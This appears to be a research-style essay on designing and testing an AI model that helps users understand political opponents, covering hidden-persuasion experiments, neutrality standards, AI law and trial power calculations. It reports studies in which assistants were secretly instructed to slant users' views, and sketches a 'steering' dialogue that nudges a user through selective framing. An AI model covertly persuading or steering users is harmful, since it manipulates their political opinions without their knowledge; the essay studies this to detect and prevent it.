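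The hidden argument was also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in the conversations where it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of its effect may have faded before the survey. The effect was larger, about 0.10, among people who had given the assistant an opening in the last 24 hours, but they were in that group because of the subjects they chose to discuss. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

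Some people also noticed the persuasion. The hidden persuasion group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could increase the effect only by having the assistant argue more often or more forcefully, which users and outside auditors could detect more easily.

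### When the user brings up the subject

These results are reassuring about an assistant that slips politics into conversations about budgeting, but less so about one that people consult to understand their opponents. Marta raises the subject herself and wants to hear about it at length, so the assistant doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring it up.

A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform is closer to her situation. In July 2026 they paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version moved toward its position by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the others. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks after that. Nine weeks after they removed the instruction,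 the difference was about 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

The hidden slant therefore had about five times the effect of the basic income instruction, probably because every participant had a reason to talk about the subject. The pilot wasn't preregistered, and it compared a slanted assistant with a balanced one rather than with no assistant.

Participants who had talked with the one-sided assistant were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This was one of the answers that changed most, and a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations remained eight weeks later. It isn't clear that this made them less accurate, because the balanced instruction itself described the research as mixed. But it suggests that a slanted assistant can change what a user thinks a group believes, and that the change can last for weeks. An assistant that slanted its account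 of the carbon tax's opponents might similarly change what Marta thinks they believe.

### Is reducing polarization a neutral goal?

Kreiss and McGregor (2024), in *A review and provocation*, dispute the claim that everyone benefits from less polarization, which a company might use to defend a hidden instruction to move people toward the center. They argue that movements for equality, such as Black Lives Matter, often polarize people because dominant groups stand to lose power and status. CITAP, a university research center, summarizes their argument under the same title and adds that researchers who ignore unequal power can't tell polarization that serves democracy from polarization that harms it. A research review from the Social Science Research Council also questions the assumptions that all polarization is bad and that it is equally bad whichever party it comes from.

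The commentary *Beyond Polarization* uses the example of the civil rights movement, whose main purpose was to win equal citizenship rather than to reduce hostility between segregationists and Black Americans. An assistant in 1960 that moved everyone toward the midpoint would have been encouraging Black Americans to accept some segregation. The midpoint also depends on how much each side demands. If opponents of the carbon tax began to demand an end to all fuel taxes, the midpoint would move toward them, and so would the advice of an assistant that aimed for it.

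Others think polarization is the more urgent danger. *A criticism of "polarization is not the problem" stances*, whose author has also written a book on reducing polarization, calls it humanity's biggest problem. Donors also disagree. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), some want civility, while others see polarization as a byproduct of change toward a more just world.

This dispute arises partly because people use one word for several things. A movement can refuse to compromise on its demands and still describe its opponents accurately, and may even treat them kindly. The organizations that sent canvassers to talk about transgender people in Miami tried to keep a law against discrimination by listening to people who disliked it. Their example suggests that a movement can show opponents goodwill without giving up on equality. It doesn't show that people who face discrimination owe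 their opponents goodwill, or that a company should try to make them feel it.

Moving people's positions toward the center is a political aim because it favors whoever would gain from a compromise. Making people feel warmer toward the other side is also political when one side threatens the other's rights. Suppose a gay man asks how many members of the other party want to end same-sex marriage, and the correct figure makes him like the party less. The assistant's answer would count as a failure if it were judged by warmth rather than accuracy.

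Accuracy is the easiest of these aims to defend to people of every party, but it isn't perfectly neutral either, because someone has to decide which mistakes to correct. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' study of green products, Democrats misjudged Republicans much more than Republicans misjudged Democrats, so an assistant that corrected every error on that subject would mostly be correcting Democrats. On another subject it might mostly correct Republicans. A company could favor one party by having its assistant correct errors on only one of those subjects, even if every answer was accurate.

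### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. These conditions closely follow the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its purpose, so a company can't avoid it just by denying that it intended to distort decisions.

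The ban clearly doesn't cover an assistant that openly and accurately answers Marta's question about the tax's opponents. A secret instruction to move her toward the center might count as a deceptive technique, but the ban's other conditions would be hard to meet. A slightly different opinion of a tax isn't obviously a decision, and it would be difficult to show that it caused anyone significant harm. The ban might be even harder to apply to giving her a false picture of her opponents, though that is the most important harm here.

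The American rule addresses political slant more directly but applies to far fewer systems. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order to their purchases.

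The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible because it separates open from hidden advocacy. But the order doesn't settle who decides what is neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, which is a position in a political dispute. It also leaves open whether an instruction to favor the center is an ideological judgment or a way of avoiding one. The order affects the assistant Marta uses at home only if its maker chooses to give all its customers the version it sells to the government.

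## How could an assistant be built and tested for this purpose?

Researchers have tested most of the parts of an assistant that could help Marta understand the carbon tax's opponents, but usually one at a time and for other purposes. The table lists seven of these parts in the order a conversation might follow. A "default" is something the assistant does unless the user turns it off, and a "choice" is something it does only if the user asks for it or accepts an offer.

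| Behavior | Default or choice |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the user wants the other side's case | Default, once per subject |
| Ask the user to guess what opponents think | Default when the user asks about opponents, but easy to skip |
| Show survey data | Default |
| Give the case in terms its holders accept | Default whenever the assistant explains a view |
| Quote real people | Choice |
| Invite the user to restate the view | Choice |
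| Point to a conversation with a real person | Choice |

No experiment has tested the offer itself, but there is some reason to keep it short. Velez and colleagues used a scoring model, trained on people's preferences, to compare two replies to the same user message. In 67% of pairs, the reply that could mention basic income only in passing scored higher than the one written under instructions to persuade openly. The people with the worst picture of their opponents may turn down the offer, so if Marta's own text contains a false claim about opponents, the assistant should point it out without asking first, as it would a wrong date.

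An assistant should show users their guess about the other side's views next to the survey data. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025), 483 Democrats and Republicans guessed how strongly the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. A control group then saw no data, while the others saw their guess next to the real average. Some of them saw only the average, some also saw a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, and some also saw dots showing the full spread. People who saw the dots later recalled the other party's answers most accurately. Those who saw only the average came close, and the bar worked less well.

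Dots would also show Marta how much the tax's opponents differ. But the experiment tested recall only minutes later, and it can't show what guessing adds because everyone guessed first. Survey data can also easily lose its influence. Markant and colleagues cite a study in which a note about the uncertainty of polls eliminated a correction's effect on people's own attitudes. An assistant should still give a poll's date and margin of error, even if some users then trust the poll less.

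A case that opponents would accept as their own may persuade Marta, which is fine if she asked for it and the assistant makes clear whose case it is. Quotations need more care because canvassers' stories changed voters' minds about policy, but nobody has shown that such stories make people more accurate about opponents' views. The assistant should therefore offer quotations rather than insert them without asking, and choose several that match the survey results.

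Restating a view can change the user's opinion too. Gamba and colleagues rewarded students for arguing an assigned side persuasively and sincerely. Those who wrote for the side they opposed moved 0.91 points toward it on a five-point scale, and about two weeks later they were still 0.73 points closer. Those who wrote for their own side hardly moved. Only 50 students did the writing exercise, so the estimates are rough, but they are a reason to ask Marta for a one-sentence description rather than a persuasive essay. Few people may want to write even that, since an estimated 16% to 33% of students, depending on the group, would have repeated the exercise without pay.

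Sway's quizzes for students are multiple-choice (Bowdoin College, *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*, 2026). They are an easier check than asking students to explain a classmate's view, because a student can pass by recognizing the right answer.

Meeting a real opponent has the best record of improving feelings, but a meeting can go badly, and Marta may not want a company to know whom she talks to. The assistant could give her the details of a program and let her arrange any meeting herself. For example, Unify America's College Bowl pairs students with different politics for one-on-one conversations online. *Promoting Students' Engagement in Civil Dialogue* describes a pilot with 47 students and a randomized trial of such conversations. Both studies looked at students' willingness to speak up and their attitudes toward people who disagree, but not at accuracy.

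### Two conversations that look alike

Suppose Marta asks for help with a letter to a newspaper supporting the tax. Her draft says that most opponents deny climate change. The table shows the assistant's lines in two versions of the conversation, with an asterisk by each line that differs. In both versions, Marta guesses 70% after line 2 and asks to hear from some opponents after line 3. The survey and the people are invented.

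| Line | Version that informs | Version that steers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I've fixed the grammar. Your letter says most opponents deny climate change. Do you want to check that against a survey?" | Same |
| 2 | "What percentage would you guess?" | Same |
| 3 | "In this survey it was 30%. 62% said the tax would cost drivers too much, and 48% didn't trust the government to return the money. People could give several reasons." | Same |
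| 4* | "Here are three of them: a driver who would pay every day, a shop owner who expects the government to keep the money, and a retired man who thinks climate change is a hoax, which the evidence contradicts." | "Here is one of them, a nurse with two children who would have to give up her night shifts." |
| 5* | "Supporters say a rebate would cover the cost for most families. Opponents reply that a later government could cancel it." | "A rebate might cover the cost for most families, but a later government could cancel it." |
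| 6* | "If you like, put their main objection in a sentence, and I'll compare it with what they said." | "If you like, write the strongest case against the tax you can, and I'll help you improve it." |
| 7* | "Do you want to correct the sentence about opponents?" | "Do you want me to make the letter more balanced?" |
| 8 | "A local group arranges conversations between supporters and opponents. Do you want the details?" | Same |

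Everything in the right-hand column could be true. Line 4 replaces a cross-section of opponents with the most sympathetic one. Line 5 contains the same facts in both versions, but in the second the assistant states the opponents' reply as its own view and ends with it. Line 6 is a request for the kind of writing that changed the students' opinions. Line 7 sounds modest, but a letter in favor of a tax is supposed to take a side, and only one sentence in it was false.

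Marta would learn the 30% figure from either version, so a test of her accuracy could give both the same score. A developer could tell the versions apart by repeating the conversation with a user on the other side. If the driver who opposes the tax wrote a letter with a false claim about its supporters, the informing version would treat him exactly as it treated Marta, while the steering version would help him strengthen his letter.

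### Letting both sides judge

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes letting the people on each side judge whether an answer describes their view fairly. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he calls the standard "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is one that the same percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible.

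Stray rejects the simpler rule that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide good reasons for changing one's mind, or argue against them. If Marta were about to learn something that counted against the tax, the model would have to keep it from her.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the standard into a calculation. They first discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. They then choose the one with the smallest difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval. Here is an invented example for the question "Should we have a carbon tax?":

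| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 80% | 40% | 40 | Yes |
| Argues against the tax | 45% | 78% | 33 | Yes |
| Covers both sides but favors the tax | 72% | 58% | 14 | Yes |
| Gives each side a paragraph | 68% | 66% | 2 | Yes |
| Refuses to answer | 35% | 35% | 0 | No |

The two sides rate the refusal equally, but both rate the two-paragraph answer higher, so the first step eliminates the refusal. Of the remaining answers, the two-paragraph answer is chosen because it has the smallest difference between the two sides' ratings.

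Stray and colleagues tested AI answers on 20 issues, including a carbon tax, with 7,434 Americans. They took questions from Reddit, collected eight AI answers to each, and had people on both sides rate their approval, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. These answers did best on 12 of the 20 issues. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favored, surprisingly little more than the balanced answers, and less than 0.5 with the other side. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers had a wider gap between the two sides, averaging 0.60 on the more conservative side and 0.72 on the more liberal side.

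Balanced answers lost more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

The standard is useful for an assistant like Marta's because the tax's opponents wouldn't approve of a caricature of themselves. But people can approve of an inaccurate account. Opponents might prefer one that leaves out the 30% who deny climate change, and supporters might not notice the omission. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion also rose and fell together, so they may reflect how much people liked an answer overall more than how well it described them. A developer would need survey data to check for omissions that both sides accept.

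### Neutral by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer can be completely neutral. Presenting both sides already favors values such as tolerance, the midpoint between two parties is itself a political position, and silence helps whichever side is stronger. Models also learn from slanted text and from people with opinions. Even a model that is balanced on average can give a user a slanted answer, because its answers vary.

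The researchers don't conclude that developers should stop trying. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

- **In a single answer:** refuse, reply without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label the answer's bias.
- **Across one system:** treat all users alike, mirror each user's own leaning, or disclose the system's leanings.
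- **Across the market:** have many systems with different leanings.

Some of these are clearly better than others for helping users understand their opponents. A refusal would leave Marta with her guess of 70%, and an assistant that mirrored her leaning might confirm it. Presenting the reasonable views, treating supporters and opponents alike, and publishing the assistant's instructions all fit the aim. Outsiders can use the published instructions to check whether the company means to treat both sides the same way.

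An assistant can also present several views when it should answer directly. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought a direct answer was appropriate for these questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave several perspectives 69% of the time.

### False claims and extra sides

Stray and colleagues tested only questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, not factual ones such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested this. The standard could easily fail when a false belief is popular. If the assistant says that climate change is real, people who deny it may disapprove, and an answer that avoided the subject might score better.

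An assistant can avoid this problem by separating what people believe from whether it is true. It should report that 30% of the tax's opponents deny climate change, give their reasons as they would, and then say in its own voice that the evidence contradicts them, as in line 4 of the informing version. The developer should ask deniers whether the answer describes their view correctly, not whether they like the correction. The assistant should treat Marta's side the same way. If supporters commonly believe that the tax would cost nobody anything, it should correct that too.

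Many questions also have more than two sides. Some environmentalists oppose the carbon tax because they would rather ban coal, and an answer with one paragraph for and one against would leave them out. Including every position would make the answer unreadable. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that chooses a fixed number of positions, *k*, to represent *n* people. It guarantees a place to any group of at least *n*/*k* people whose views are similar enough. With 1,000 people and four positions, a group needs at least 250 members to be guaranteed a place. A group of 80 who want to ban coal would have that guarantee only if the answer covered at least 13 positions.

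This rule selects views by how many people hold them, regardless of the quality of their arguments. That works when the user asks what opponents believe, but the best objection to the tax may come from a small group. The assistant could explain the large groups' views first, then mention that other groups exist and offer to explain theirs. Stray and colleagues would also exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, no matter how many people held them.

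### A trial in ordinary use

The experiment on hidden persuasion by Velez and colleagues is a good model for a trial. It changed only the system prompt of an assistant that people already used. A trial of understanding could give one group the ordinary assistant, a second group an assistant with the seven behaviors, and a third group the ordinary assistant plus a page of survey results. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the conversation adds anything beyond the survey data. All participants should know from the start that their assistant may bring up opposing views.

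Researchers could first test the wording of the assistant's system prompt in a short online survey. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes an open-source tool that puts a chatbot inside common survey software and lets researchers give each group a different system prompt.

The main outcome should be how accurately participants predict the other side's answers to a dozen questions without the assistant's help. Researchers would compare the predictions with a new survey of that side. A small bonus for accurate predictions would discourage participants from exaggerating out of dislike. Some questions should ask what percentage of opponents hold a view, so that researchers can also identify participants who think their opponents are all alike.

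Participants would also write a few sentences explaining why the other side holds its view. People who hold that view would then rate these explanations, mixed in with explanations by others on their side, much as in the ideological Turing test by Brand and colleagues. The raters shouldn't know which assistant a writer had used.

To check for steering, researchers would measure participants' own opinions before and after, separately for each side. Suppose supporters and opponents of the tax both move 0.3 points against it on a seven-point scale. The assistant has shifted opinion in one direction, even though the gap between the sides is unchanged. If supporters instead move 0.3 points down and opponents 0.3 points up, the assistant has pulled people toward the middle, but the overall average barely changes if the sides are equal in number. Researchers should therefore report changes in both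 the average and the gap.

Neither kind of shift proves that the assistant is biased, since people may have learned something. It would be more worrying if shifts on 20 issues nearly all favored the same party. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls is another check, but they warn developers not to train models to match the polls.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the accuracy test after one month and again after six. They should commit to this beforehand. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after their first, but canceled it because the first effect was so small.

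The closest study now planned is of Sway, a platform that the foundation AVDF gave $341,647 to expand. AVDF's *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* (2026) announces a large study that will cover students' understanding of competing arguments. The early results it reports are still about whether students feel they understand, such as whether they agree with "I can understand people who disagree with me".

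### How many people would it need?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually want 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, each then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The synthetic contact studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest planning for *d* = 0.46 right after a conversation and *d* = 0.12 a week later, which were among their results for warmth. Their uncontrolled estimate for accuracy was also 0.46.

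| Effect to detect | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.46 | 15.7 / 0.2116 | about 74 |
| *d* = 0.12 | 15.7 / 0.0144 | about 1,090 |
| *d* = 0.072 | 15.7 / 0.00518 | about 3,030 |

Detecting an effect about a quarter as large takes almost 15 times as many people. A trial with 100 people per group could therefore detect the immediate gain but would probably miss what remained a week later.

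The last row is closer to the conditions of a trial in ordinary use. Political subjects rarely come up, and the hidden argument about basic income reached only 60% of the people assigned to it. If the effect is 0.12 for 60% of a group and zero for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072. If only 81% of people stay to answer the final survey, as in the basic income experiment, each group has to start with about 3,740 people.

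Recruiting enough participants would be difficult. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At that rate, even two groups of 3,740 would take almost 12 million invitations.

Testing accuracy both before and after the trial would reduce the number of participants needed. If the two scores have a correlation of *r*, researchers who adjust for the first score need only 1 − *r*² times as many people, or about half as many when *r* is 0.7. The correlation may be lower because guesses about opponents vary a lot from one survey to the next, but averaging a dozen questions should help.

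The researchers could also pay everyone to look into one contested issue a week with their assistant, so that more people encounter the behaviors being tested. This would make the trial less like ordinary use, but closer to what Marta does when she sets out to learn why people oppose her tax. Velez and colleagues set similar tasks, such as checking political claims, during the four weeks before their experiment began.
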